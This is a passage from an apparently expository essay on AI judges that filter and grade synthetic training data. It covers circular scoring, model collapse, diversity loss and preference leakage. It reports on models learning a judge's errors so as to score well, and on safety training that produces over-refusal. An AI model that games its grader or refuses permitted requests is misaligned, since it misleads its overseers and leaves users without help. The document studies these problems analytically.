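Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe a problem that fits the finished model better. They reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, researchers graded the software against a human reading of the same image the software had received. In a study of cadavers, a single flat digital X-ray showed only about 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, and both the dentist and the software will miss a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show. Alkhattab and Bokhary call these correlated errors on a shared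 source. They differ from incorporation bias because the software's output hadn't entered the human labels. Hiding that output from the dentist doesn't fix the errors, but using a reference made from other information can. For example, a three-dimensional scan found 89% of the lesions in the same cadavers.

One commercial family of products has results of both kinds. In a study of 60 teeth, it found 92.3% of the lesions that two readers had marked on the same X-rays. In a study of 339 teeth, it found 47.9% of the affected teeth that specialists identified from separate three-dimensional scans. The studies involved different patients and conditions, so the change of reference may explain only part of the gap. Clinicians reached 65.3% in the second study, which suggests that the X-rays were part of the difficulty.

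In the training loop, the judge and the trained model both rely on the same spec, so neither can be expected to detect what the spec leaves out. A second judge given the same spec can't be expected to detect those omissions either.

### Double dipping

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used the term "double dipping" for selecting what to analyse and then analysing it with the same data. To demonstrate the problem, they used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They selected the voxels, small regions of the scan, that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a program on half the scanning runs and used it to identify the task and the kind of object in the other half. It was right over 90% of the time on both.

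Then they ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. They had picked the voxels using all the runs, including the half they kept for testing, so they had selected voxels that happened to look consistent across both halves. When they selected voxels from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Part of the original finding was therefore real, but the first analysis could not show which part.

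Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this error in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a minor result.

Grading the filtered data with the same judge that filtered it is a form of what neuroscientists call double dipping. Their remedy is to test on independent data, which works for brain scans because random noise differs from one scan to the next. It helps less when grading the finished model. Some of the judge's errors are random too, such as a slip on one long answer that it wouldn't repeat on another, and fresh prompts reduce the effect of those. But a judge that consistently misreads the specification will misread it on fresh prompts as well.

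### One thousand filtered answers

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 800 of them comply with the spec. The judge accepts 95% of the compliant answers and 30% of the others.

| | Compliant | Non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator writes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Judge accepts | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Same judge accepts again | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Independent judge accepts | 722 | 18 | 740 |

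The filter keeps 820 of the 1,000 answers, and 760 of those (92.7%) comply, which is a real improvement on 80%. Suppose the developer then uses the same judge to grade the accepted set, and the judge is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The score is 100%, because the judge has already passed every answer in the set, including the 60 that don't comply. Any deterministic judge would give a score of 100% to the answers it had accepted, even if its criteria had nothing to do with compliance.

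Now a second judge grades the 820 answers. It has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent of the first judge's. It accepts 95% of the 760 compliant answers and 30% of the 60 noncompliant ones, which makes 740 in all, or 90.2%, below the true rate of 92.7%. The judge wrongly rejects 38 compliant answers but wrongly accepts only 18 noncompliant ones, because so few of those are left. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake balance when 85.7% of the answers comply. The judge overstates compliance below that level, as it did with the unfiltered set (82% against a true 80%), and understates it above.

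Of the 9.8-point drop from 100% to 90.2% under the new judge, 7.3 points were inflation in the old score and the other 2.5 were the new judge's own error.

If the developer knows the error rates, it can undo this. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the judge's chances of accepting a compliant and a non-compliant answer, the share it accepts is

$$S = aT + b(1 - T)$$

and solving for the true compliant share gives

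$$T = \frac{S - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.902 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} \approx 0.927$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. To estimate $a$ and $b$, the developer has people label a sample of answers as compliant or not, then counts how often the judge accepts answers in each group. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people shown a model's answer tended to agree with it, even when it was plainly wrong.

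The correction removes only the error in the judge's reading. If people label the sample by the text of the spec, the result is $T$, and an answer with proper CPR instructions still counts as a failure. To get $B$, they would have to label by what the writers intended, which is a harder task.

The formula also can't correct the circular score. With $S = 1$, it gives an impossible 107.7%. The error rates came from unfiltered answers, but on the accepted set the judge accepts every answer, compliant or not, so $a$ and $b$ are both 1 there. The formula then divides by zero, and the judge's verdicts carry no information.

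Dietz and colleagues ran something close to this example on real data. They took 60 search systems from a 2024 competition in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and scored them using Umbrela, a model judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query. For the systems as submitted, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-ordered each system's results by Umbrela's ratings. Scores from human assessments improved, so using the judge inside the system was worthwhile. But when they also used Umbrela's ratings to score the re-ordered results, twelve systems got over 0.95 out of 1, while scores from human assessments put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors now disagreed on 18% of pairs.

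Here too, filtering with the judge improved the data but made the judge's scores an unreliable measure of how much. However, the experiment reused the same ratings on the same documents, so it is evidence about regrading filtered data. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned from a judge and then answers new questions.

### A trained model on new prompts

For such a model, the charge of circularity depends on whether it has learned the judge's errors. If the 60 bad answers that passed the filter have nothing in common, the model will learn little from them beyond a slight looseness about the rules. But if most of them open with condolences and then explain the password reset, the model may well learn that pattern, and the judge will accept it again on new prompts. Similarly, if the 40 good answers that the judge rejected share a feature, the model may learn to avoid it. Reinforcement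 learning adds to the risk because it can reward answers that the original generator would rarely have written.

The example can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the trained model complies on 92.7% of new prompts, the same as its training data. On some share $c$ of the prompts it has learned what the judge will accept, so the judge passes the answer whether or not it complies. On the rest the judge makes its usual errors. The score is then

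$$S = c + (1 - c) \times 0.902$$

The score is 90.2% when $c = 0$, below the true 92.7%. It equals the true figure when $c$ is a quarter and reaches 100% when $c$ is 1. A model can therefore have learned some of the judge's errors and still score below its true compliance. Writing about dental software, Alkhattab and Bokhary make the general point that independent errors push the reported figure below the truth, imitation of the labeller pushes it above, and readers can't tell from the reported figure which has happened.

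Reusing the spec and the judge makes it possible for a score to be inflated, but it doesn't establish that a given score is inflated, or even whether the error raises or lowers it. This is a weakness in the critics' case, at least in its simple form.

A generator and a judge that share a model and a rubric don't automatically make the same mistakes, either. In *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Python code as 150 imaginary students, each assigned a level in 24 skills. The same model then scored the code with the same rubric. Perfect agreement between the two roles would have reproduced the assigned levels. The correlation between scores and assigned levels was 0.698, so the scores recovered about half of the variation, and they were on average 0.059 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation reached 0.88 for skills that leave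 an obvious trace in the code, such as checking a value before storing it, but was close to zero for some design skills.

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the overrating to the model's preference for its own writing. Their data can't quite establish that, because they compared the scores with the skill level they had requested, not with an independent assessment of the code. When code meant to look like a beginner's scored too high, the judge may have been too generous, or the generator may have written code that was too good. They note that the model struggled to produce authentically incompetent code. Still, the overrating is what we would expect from the earlier argument. A shared rubric holds the generator and judge to the same standard when a rule is easy to check, but it guarantees much less when the rule takes judgment, as "a lawful alternative" does.

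A developer can look for learned errors directly by having people label the trained model's own answers and recalculating $a$ and $b$. If the model has learned to get past the judge, $b$ will have gone up. Using the old error rates would miss this, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading the wrong error rates can be. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and was considerably better at judging Qwen's. Neither model had trained against the judge, and such training would give more reason to expect a model's error rates to differ.

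This matters most when comparing models. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) found that an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the measured difference in accuracy between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Two models trained with the same spec and judge may have similar advantages, so much of the bias could cancel out. Comparing a model trained on the current policy with an older one trained on the previous policy is closer to the case where the bias was strong. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 may be an example.

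## The case that filtering narrows behaviour

A filter can harm a model even when it doesn't inflate scores. If a judge accepts some good answers more readily than others, the less favoured ones become rarer in the training data, and the model learns to give them less often.

Filtering is meant to narrow behaviour to some extent. If the judge rejects both the password reset and the next-of-kin advice as answers to the widow, the trained model loses one bad answer and one that the rule's writers would probably have welcomed. Each loss lowers a count of different answers by one, so critics of filtering have to show which kind of answer was lost.

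### Model collapse without a filter

The worry about narrowing began with research on training that involved no judge. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each new model learns from the output of the one before, and called the result model collapse. According to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), the early rounds lose the rare material, and the output eventually converges until it varies very little.

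Chance alone can narrow a model's behaviour. Suppose a model uses a certain turn of phrase once in 1,000 answers, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of its answers. The phrase has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If the new model learns only from those answers, it will never use the phrase, and neither will its successors.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, used a statistical model of language to show that collapse is unavoidable when all the training data is synthetic, but avoidable when enough real data is mixed in. Collapse may also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that a model close to the statistical ideal might need very many rounds to forget reasonably common words. Some later researchers, cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), argue that the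 severe results depend on strong assumptions and that realistic training is less vulnerable.

A developer who trains one model on one batch of synthetic answers is unlikely to see it collapse by chance. But a judge adds a consistent preference, which can matter from the first round of training.

### A verifier that is slightly wrong

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what a filter does in one of the simplest settings in statistics. The truth is a linear relationship,

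$$y = x^\top \theta^\star + \xi$$

where $x$ is a list of inputs, $\theta^\star$ is the list of true weights and $\xi$ is random noise. A developer estimates the weights from a little real data, uses the estimate to generate synthetic pairs of $x$ and $y$, and passes these to a verifier. The developer then makes a new estimate from the accepted pairs alone and repeats the process.

The verifier has its own opinion about the weights, centred on $\theta_c$, and it accepts a pair if

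$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The condition requires $y$ to be close to the verifier's prediction. The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. For a spec, $\theta^\star$ would correspond roughly to what the writers intended and $\theta_c$ to how the judge interprets the spec.

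In a single round, filtering trades one kind of error for another. It removes wild values, which makes the new estimate steadier, but it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's opinion. Yi and colleagues reduce the problem to estimating a single number, where the expected squared error after one round, in units of the noise variance, is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}$$

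Here $n_0$ is the number of real measurements and $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic ones. The other terms describe the noise left after filtering, where $m_1$ is its average (zero for an unbiased verifier), $m_2$ is its variance and $m_3$ measures its asymmetry.

Suppose the true value is 0, and the developer has 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them gives an expected squared error of 0.010. The developer then generates an unlimited number of synthetic measurements, and the verifier keeps those within 1 of its own centre, which is 0.12 too high. Here $m_1$ is about 0.085 and $m_2$ about 0.29, so the first round lowers the error to 0.008 even though the verifier is biased. After a second round the error is 0.012, which is worse than with the real data alone, and it keeps rising towards $0.12^2$, or 0.0144.

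Yi and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the verifier's centre and the estimate after $k$ rounds. One more round gives

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1, where $p$ is the number of weights to estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of accepted pairs for each weight in that round. The first term shrinks the old distance every time, and the second vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. What remains is the verifier's centre $\theta_c$, whatever the model started with. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner but doesn't change the destination.

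This theorem is about drift more than loss of variety. It assumes one right answer, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines diversity and quality into a single distance. The theorem still supports the critics' claim that repeated filtering replaces the model's errors with the judge's.

A result in their appendix may be closer to safety training. If the verifier rejects values above a limit but accepts anything below it, the estimate never settles and eventually falls below any given number. A safety judge that rejects dangerous answers but accepts any amount of caution is one-sided in the same way, so repeated filtering with it could make a model increasingly cautious. The separate helpfulness score that OpenAI used for GPT-5 sets a limit on caution.

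### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues then tried the procedure on real data. They trained a small image generator on 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored each new image, and they retrained the generator on the top 10%. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. Retraining without the filter made the images much worse.

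Yi and colleagues also tracked the negative evidence lower bound, which measures how poorly the generator accounts for real test images. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. By round 50 it was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The digits were sharper, which is what the verifier selected for, but the generator still matched the full range of real handwriting poorly.

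To guard against narrowing, the researchers picked the top 10% separately for each digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the training data. The verifier still rejected a disproportionate share of the harder-to-generate kinds of image, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason why progress stopped. The other is that 500 images contain limited variety to begin with. Quotas are simple to set for ten known digits, but a developer filtering answers about account security has no such list of the good ways to answer a widow.

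For their language experiment, Yi and colleagues used SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, and XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They fine-tuned the model on 12.5% of the training set, had it summarise the training articles, and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the model's score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while a model retrained without the filter stayed near its starting score. The verifier could compare the model's summaries with human ones, which is much better guidance than a spec gives a judge. The model also wrote only its most likely summary of each article, so the experiment can't show whether it lost alternatives.

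### Imperfect judges can prevent collapse

The strongest theoretical support for filtering comes from Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They consider a generator that labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and incorrect ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a model trained on what survives is perfectly accurate as long as $p$ is below

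$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and wrong every time if $p$ is above it. The condition amounts to correct labels outnumbering incorrect ones after filtering. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 95% of compliant answers and 30% of the others, would have a $p_\star$ of 0.76. In this idealised setting, the generator could be wrong three times out of four and the trained model would still learn the right rule.

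Feng and colleagues found a weaker version of this in practice. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unfiltered answers did worse than the first model. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. With 10 million filtered answers, the new model began to beat the original at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through roughly half of the wrong answers.

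Feng and colleagues' second experiment shows how hard it can be to choose a verifier. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model fine-tuned on a small part of a news collection, summarised all the articles, and different verifiers picked which summaries to train on. When Llama-2 selected the summaries it was most confident about, the retrained model beat the original. When the stronger Llama-3 selected them, the result was about as good as random selection. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured samples that were easy to learn. They also point out that Llama-2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries, so the training set covered a different mix of news.

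That explanation is a reason to worry about narrowing, because a filter that prefers easy examples can discard unusual ones. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and similarity to human summaries, neither of which has to fall when a model gives one good answer where it used to give five. Their results are good evidence that an imperfect filter can raise quality, but they don't show what happens to the range of good answers.

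### Three acceptable styles

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, deal with variety directly. They had in mind people who ask an image generator for several pictures and keep their favourite, which later ends up in the training data of the next generator. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the current model produces output $x$, and $r(x)$ is how much the chooser likes it, then with many candidates to choose from the next model has

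$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Outputs with above-average appeal become more common and the rest become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising and that its variance goes to zero. In the end the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

Defenders of filtering can reply that if a judge treats all acceptable answers alike, filtering removes the unacceptable ones and leaves the balance among the rest unchanged. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that, with a pass-or-fail verifier, fine-tuning on the accepted samples fits the original model's distribution minus whatever the verifier rejects. Unwanted narrowing therefore requires a judge that accepts some good answers more often than others.

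That is not a demanding requirement. Imagine three styles of answer to the widow, all of which the rule's writers would accept. Half of the generator's answers are short refusals with condolences, 30% are longer refusals that explain the rule, and 20% give next-of-kin advice. The judge accepts the three styles at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, because it is less sure about the longer ones. If each new model reproduces the proportions of its training data exactly, then after $n$ rounds a style with starting share $s_i$ and acceptance rate $a_i$ has the share

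$$\frac{s_i a_i^n}{\sum_j s_j a_j^n}$$

| Rounds of filtering | Short refusal | Explained refusal | Next-of-kin advice | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 29.6% | 14.8% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64.9% | 27.4% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 83.9% | 15.5% | 0.6% | 1.6 |

The last column measures variety as the number of equally common styles that would have the same entropy. One round of filtering does little damage, but ten rounds almost eliminate the most useful answer, even though the judge accepts it more than half the time in every round. A compliance test would not detect this loss, because all three styles comply.

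If half of the training data in every round were fresh data from the original mix, the shares would instead settle at about 55%, 29% and 16%, however many rounds the developer ran.

Ferbach and colleagues observed both patterns with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became steadily more unequal, because some were easier for the classifier to recognise than others. Mixing two parts real images with one part filtered images kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*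 (2025), reports a similar drift towards aeroplanes and a similar counteracting effect from real data.

### Once through the filter, then reinforcement learning

Developers who train from a spec don't normally run ten rounds of filtering. In deliberative alignment, they filter the fine-tuning data once, and they usually train on plenty of other material too. By the arithmetic above, this should narrow the model's behaviour very little.

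A filter can be much stricter than the one in the example. To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues kept only answers with full marks on three criteria. If answers in the three styles passed each criterion independently, at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, one pass would have the same effect as three rounds in the table, and the share of next-of-kin advice would drop from 20% to 7.7%.

Reinforcement learning then puts the judge back to work. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes research by Xiong and colleagues, who argue that a widely used reinforcement learning method, GRPO, reduces under the usual assumptions to repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. Ferbach and colleagues draw a similar connection to RLHF. Developers often include a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for straying from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional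 to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Running $t$ rounds of selection from many candidates has the same effect as setting $\beta = 1/t$.

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. In the earlier GPT-5 illustration, the condolences earned 0.5 and the borderline next-of-kin advice 0.36. The optimum multiplies the odds of condolences over next-of-kin advice by about 4 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 1,100 when $\beta = 0.02$. Developers stop training well before this optimum, so these figures show the direction of the pressure, not its likely result.

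### Variety before and after training

The best measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). It used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. All the copies have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant.

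Two branches of the family went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The Think branch learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples generated by two teacher models. The Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on data from a broader set of sources. A third branch, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which lets researchers see what that stage does alone.

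Across 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times. They turned the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured variety as the average distance between the vectors. The figures give each model's variety as a percentage of the base model's.

| Branch | Change in fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
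|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning did much less damage than the theory might suggest, likely because it mostly rewarded things a program can check, so every correct answer received the same reward. A judge that scores adherence to a spec from 0 to 1 can easily score one good answer above another. There were exceptions even with checkable rewards. On a set of school maths problems, the last stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct model. RL-Zero's range came with lower accuracy, as it solved between 50% and 61% of those problems, against 93% for Think.

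The biggest loss of variety came from fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to use more teachers. Their evidence is suggestive. Retraining the narrowed Think model on broader data, in the Instruct branch, recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. A spec pipeline often has a single generator, as STAR-1 did, so its data may be narrow before any filtering, and critics who blame only the filter may be blaming the wrong stage.

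#### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues also separated wanted from unwanted narrowing, at least for tasks with checkable answers, by measuring variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. If a model had merely stopped making mistakes, its correct answers should be as varied as before.

The results differed widely by task. On IFEval, where prompts include instructions such as a required format, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for maths and 38% for one set of programming problems. It was under 10% for another set, HumanEval, but comparing the structure of the programs showed that correct HumanEval solutions had also become more alike. IFEval is probably the closest of these tasks to following a spec, and most of the variety lost there was in ways of following the instructions correctly.

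Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, which have no agreed correct answers. The researchers caution that they measured how far answers had converged, not which viewpoints had gone. On creative writing, a judge model preferred both finished branches' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories were much more alike. Someone who asks for one story is better off, and the loss appears only across many stories or when the favoured answer is a bad one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had settled on the misconception.

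A simple test of variety can miss this narrowing, because the trained models often used a wider range of words than the base model while saying much the same thing. Turning off the chain of thought didn't restore the variety, so the narrowing was in the models' weights rather than the reasoning format.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and finished versions of another model, Qwen3-14B. On 200 TruthfulQA questions with ten answers each, the base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups, and the finished model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the finished model. The answers were grouped by shared word pairs, which are a crude guide to meaning, and the comparison covers all of the training after the base model without separating its stages.

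#### Isolating the filter

Two studies of programming models come closer to isolating the filter's effect, and they disagree. *MusaCoder* (2026) fine-tuned a model that writes code for graphics processors on those of its own programs that passed a set of tests. The paper reports that this step "severely constricted the output distribution" before reinforcement learning began. The training had used one fixed solution for each problem. Drawing a different solution at random from a pool of accepted ones on each pass through the data reduced the narrowing.

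In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), by contrast, a round of fine-tuning on 5,000 verified programs slightly lowered the chance that a model's first attempt was right but raised the chance that at least one of five or ten attempts was right. Narrowing would predict the opposite. The two results are compatible if the harm comes more from discarding all but one of the good answers than from rejecting bad ones.

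None of these measurements comes from a pipeline where a judge filtered answers by a written spec. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a review, concludes that current alignment training reduces diversity, and calls the question of how to make AI safe without making it more uniform "understudied". There is strong evidence that finished models are less varied, but the evidence that a judge applying a spec is responsible is still mostly theoretical.

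### Formulaic refusals

Research on refusals shows how safety training can narrow a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. *Deliberative alignment* and STAR-1 both teach a model to reason about rules before it answers, but a model can learn the usual wording of that reasoning without much of the substance.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes reasoning models that memorise safe-sounding openings. Safety training strongly affects the start of their responses, but the effect fades as the reasoning gets longer, until the models behave much as they did before the training. The paper proposes a training method that weakens such shortcuts. Across three training runs of a small Qwen model, over-refusal was 27.89% with this method, compared with 34.11% with ordinary fine-tuning. General reasoning scores also rose, so at least some of the extra refusals had no benefit.

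Stock phrases seem to be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) started with training examples that each contained a refusal and an explanation, and replaced the standard refusal sentence with 15 hand-written variants while keeping the explanations the same. Models trained on the varied versions were more willing to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Models trained on the explanations alone, with no refusal sentence, did better still. A judge that gives higher scores to familiar refusals would work against both improvements, because it would select for examples that include a refusal sentence and for less varied wording.

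A model can also stop giving answers that it still knows. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about different cultures. Models with more safety training refused more of the sensitive questions, but they were also more accurate on the ones they answered, with accuracy rising from about 0.48 for base models to 0.66 for fully trained ones. The paper interprets this to mean that training blocks the knowledge without erasing it. The accuracy figures slightly overstate the improvement, since a model that refuses questions it would have got wrong will look more accurate on the rest. Some of the refusals may therefore have been desirable.

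### Training on one constitution and grading on eleven

Narrowing can also mean that a model gains one quality at the expense of others. A developer who grades only the quality it trained won't notice the loss. *Side Effects of Character Training* examines this with 11 short constitutions, each a list of 10 to 15 statements about a trait such as humour, sarcasm, goodness or being loving. One describes deliberate misalignment. The researchers graded 11 versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on one constitution, against all 11 constitutions.

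In training, a stronger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the untrained Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. A further stage trained each version on its own written reflections about its character. The grading method came from *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025). Models judge pairs of answers against a constitution without being told which model wrote each answer, and the models that answer aren't shown the criteria. Judgments from models whose own answers score well get more weight. Chang and colleagues found that the results agreed closely with human judgments.

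Training mostly worked as intended. Trained versions scored an average of 156 Elo points higher than the original model on their own constitutions, which corresponds to about two and a half times the original's share of the judges' trust. The gains ranged from 241 points for sycophancy to 15 for goodness, probably because the original model had already been trained to be helpful and harmless.

Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The version trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points over the original on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the version trained on misalignment itself. A developer who tested the sarcastic model only for sarcasm would have called the training a success. When the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's prompt instead of training on it, the link with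 misalignment disappeared.

The misalignment scores call for some caution. EigenBench gives more weight to judges that fit the constitution well, so a badly behaved model gains influence over which models count as misaligned, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model may be a poor judge of anything. The trained versions also serve as judges, so a version's own verdicts may raise its score on the constitution it learned. The drop in goodness is harder to explain this way, because it appeared after training on all ten of the other constitutions.

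No judge filtered the answers in this training, so a filter can't have caused the side effects. They seem to come from training heavily on one short document. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, likewise found that models trained on one of four ethical constitutions took on that constitution's outlook, though whether such effects carry over to unfamiliar situations is a separate question. The constitutions and policies that AI companies use cover far more than one trait, which should make this kind of trade-off milder. A developer can check this by grading the model on qualities that its spec mentions only briefly or leaves out.

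## Whether the bias comes from a shared model or a shared text

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects the next-of-kin advice, and the generator would have made the same mistake. One possible cause is that the same model does both jobs and misinterprets "a lawful alternative" in both. Another is that the phrase is worded in a way that any model would misinterpret. Using a different model as the judge addresses only the first cause.

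Most experiments on this bias vary the models and keep the text fixed. Some use no written standard beyond a general request to pick the better answer. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about shared models than about shared specifications.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing six students. They used versions of the smaller models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so that no other model's style would already be present.

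Students with the same base model then competed in pairs on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), with the teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when teacher $j$ is the judge, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

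If both judges agree on how often each student wins, the score is zero, even when one student is far better. If the two students are evenly matched on average, the score equals a student's win rate under its own teacher minus its win rate under the other judge. A score of 28% would then mean that each student wins 64% of the time when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other judge does.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
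|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. The large scores all involve Gemini, and there is almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score only measures disagreement between judges. If they have similar biases, both could overrate both students and the score would still be about zero. A judge from another company may therefore be less independent than a developer would expect.

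Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, where the score was 23.6%. In one test, they fine-tuned new students on answers written by the trained students. The original teachers still favoured these second-generation students, with scores of 19.3% on the same prompts as before and 22.3% on new ones. Using a different judge from the same family reduced the bias more. The score fell to 8.9% with close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The older models are also weaker judges, and a judge that chooses more randomly will show less bias of any kind, so distance from the generator may not explain all of that drop.

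The researchers also diluted the teacher's answers with human-written ones, or with answers from many other models, while keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the teacher's share of the data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students showed more leakage than larger ones, perhaps because they mainly pick up features that recur often, such as formatting.

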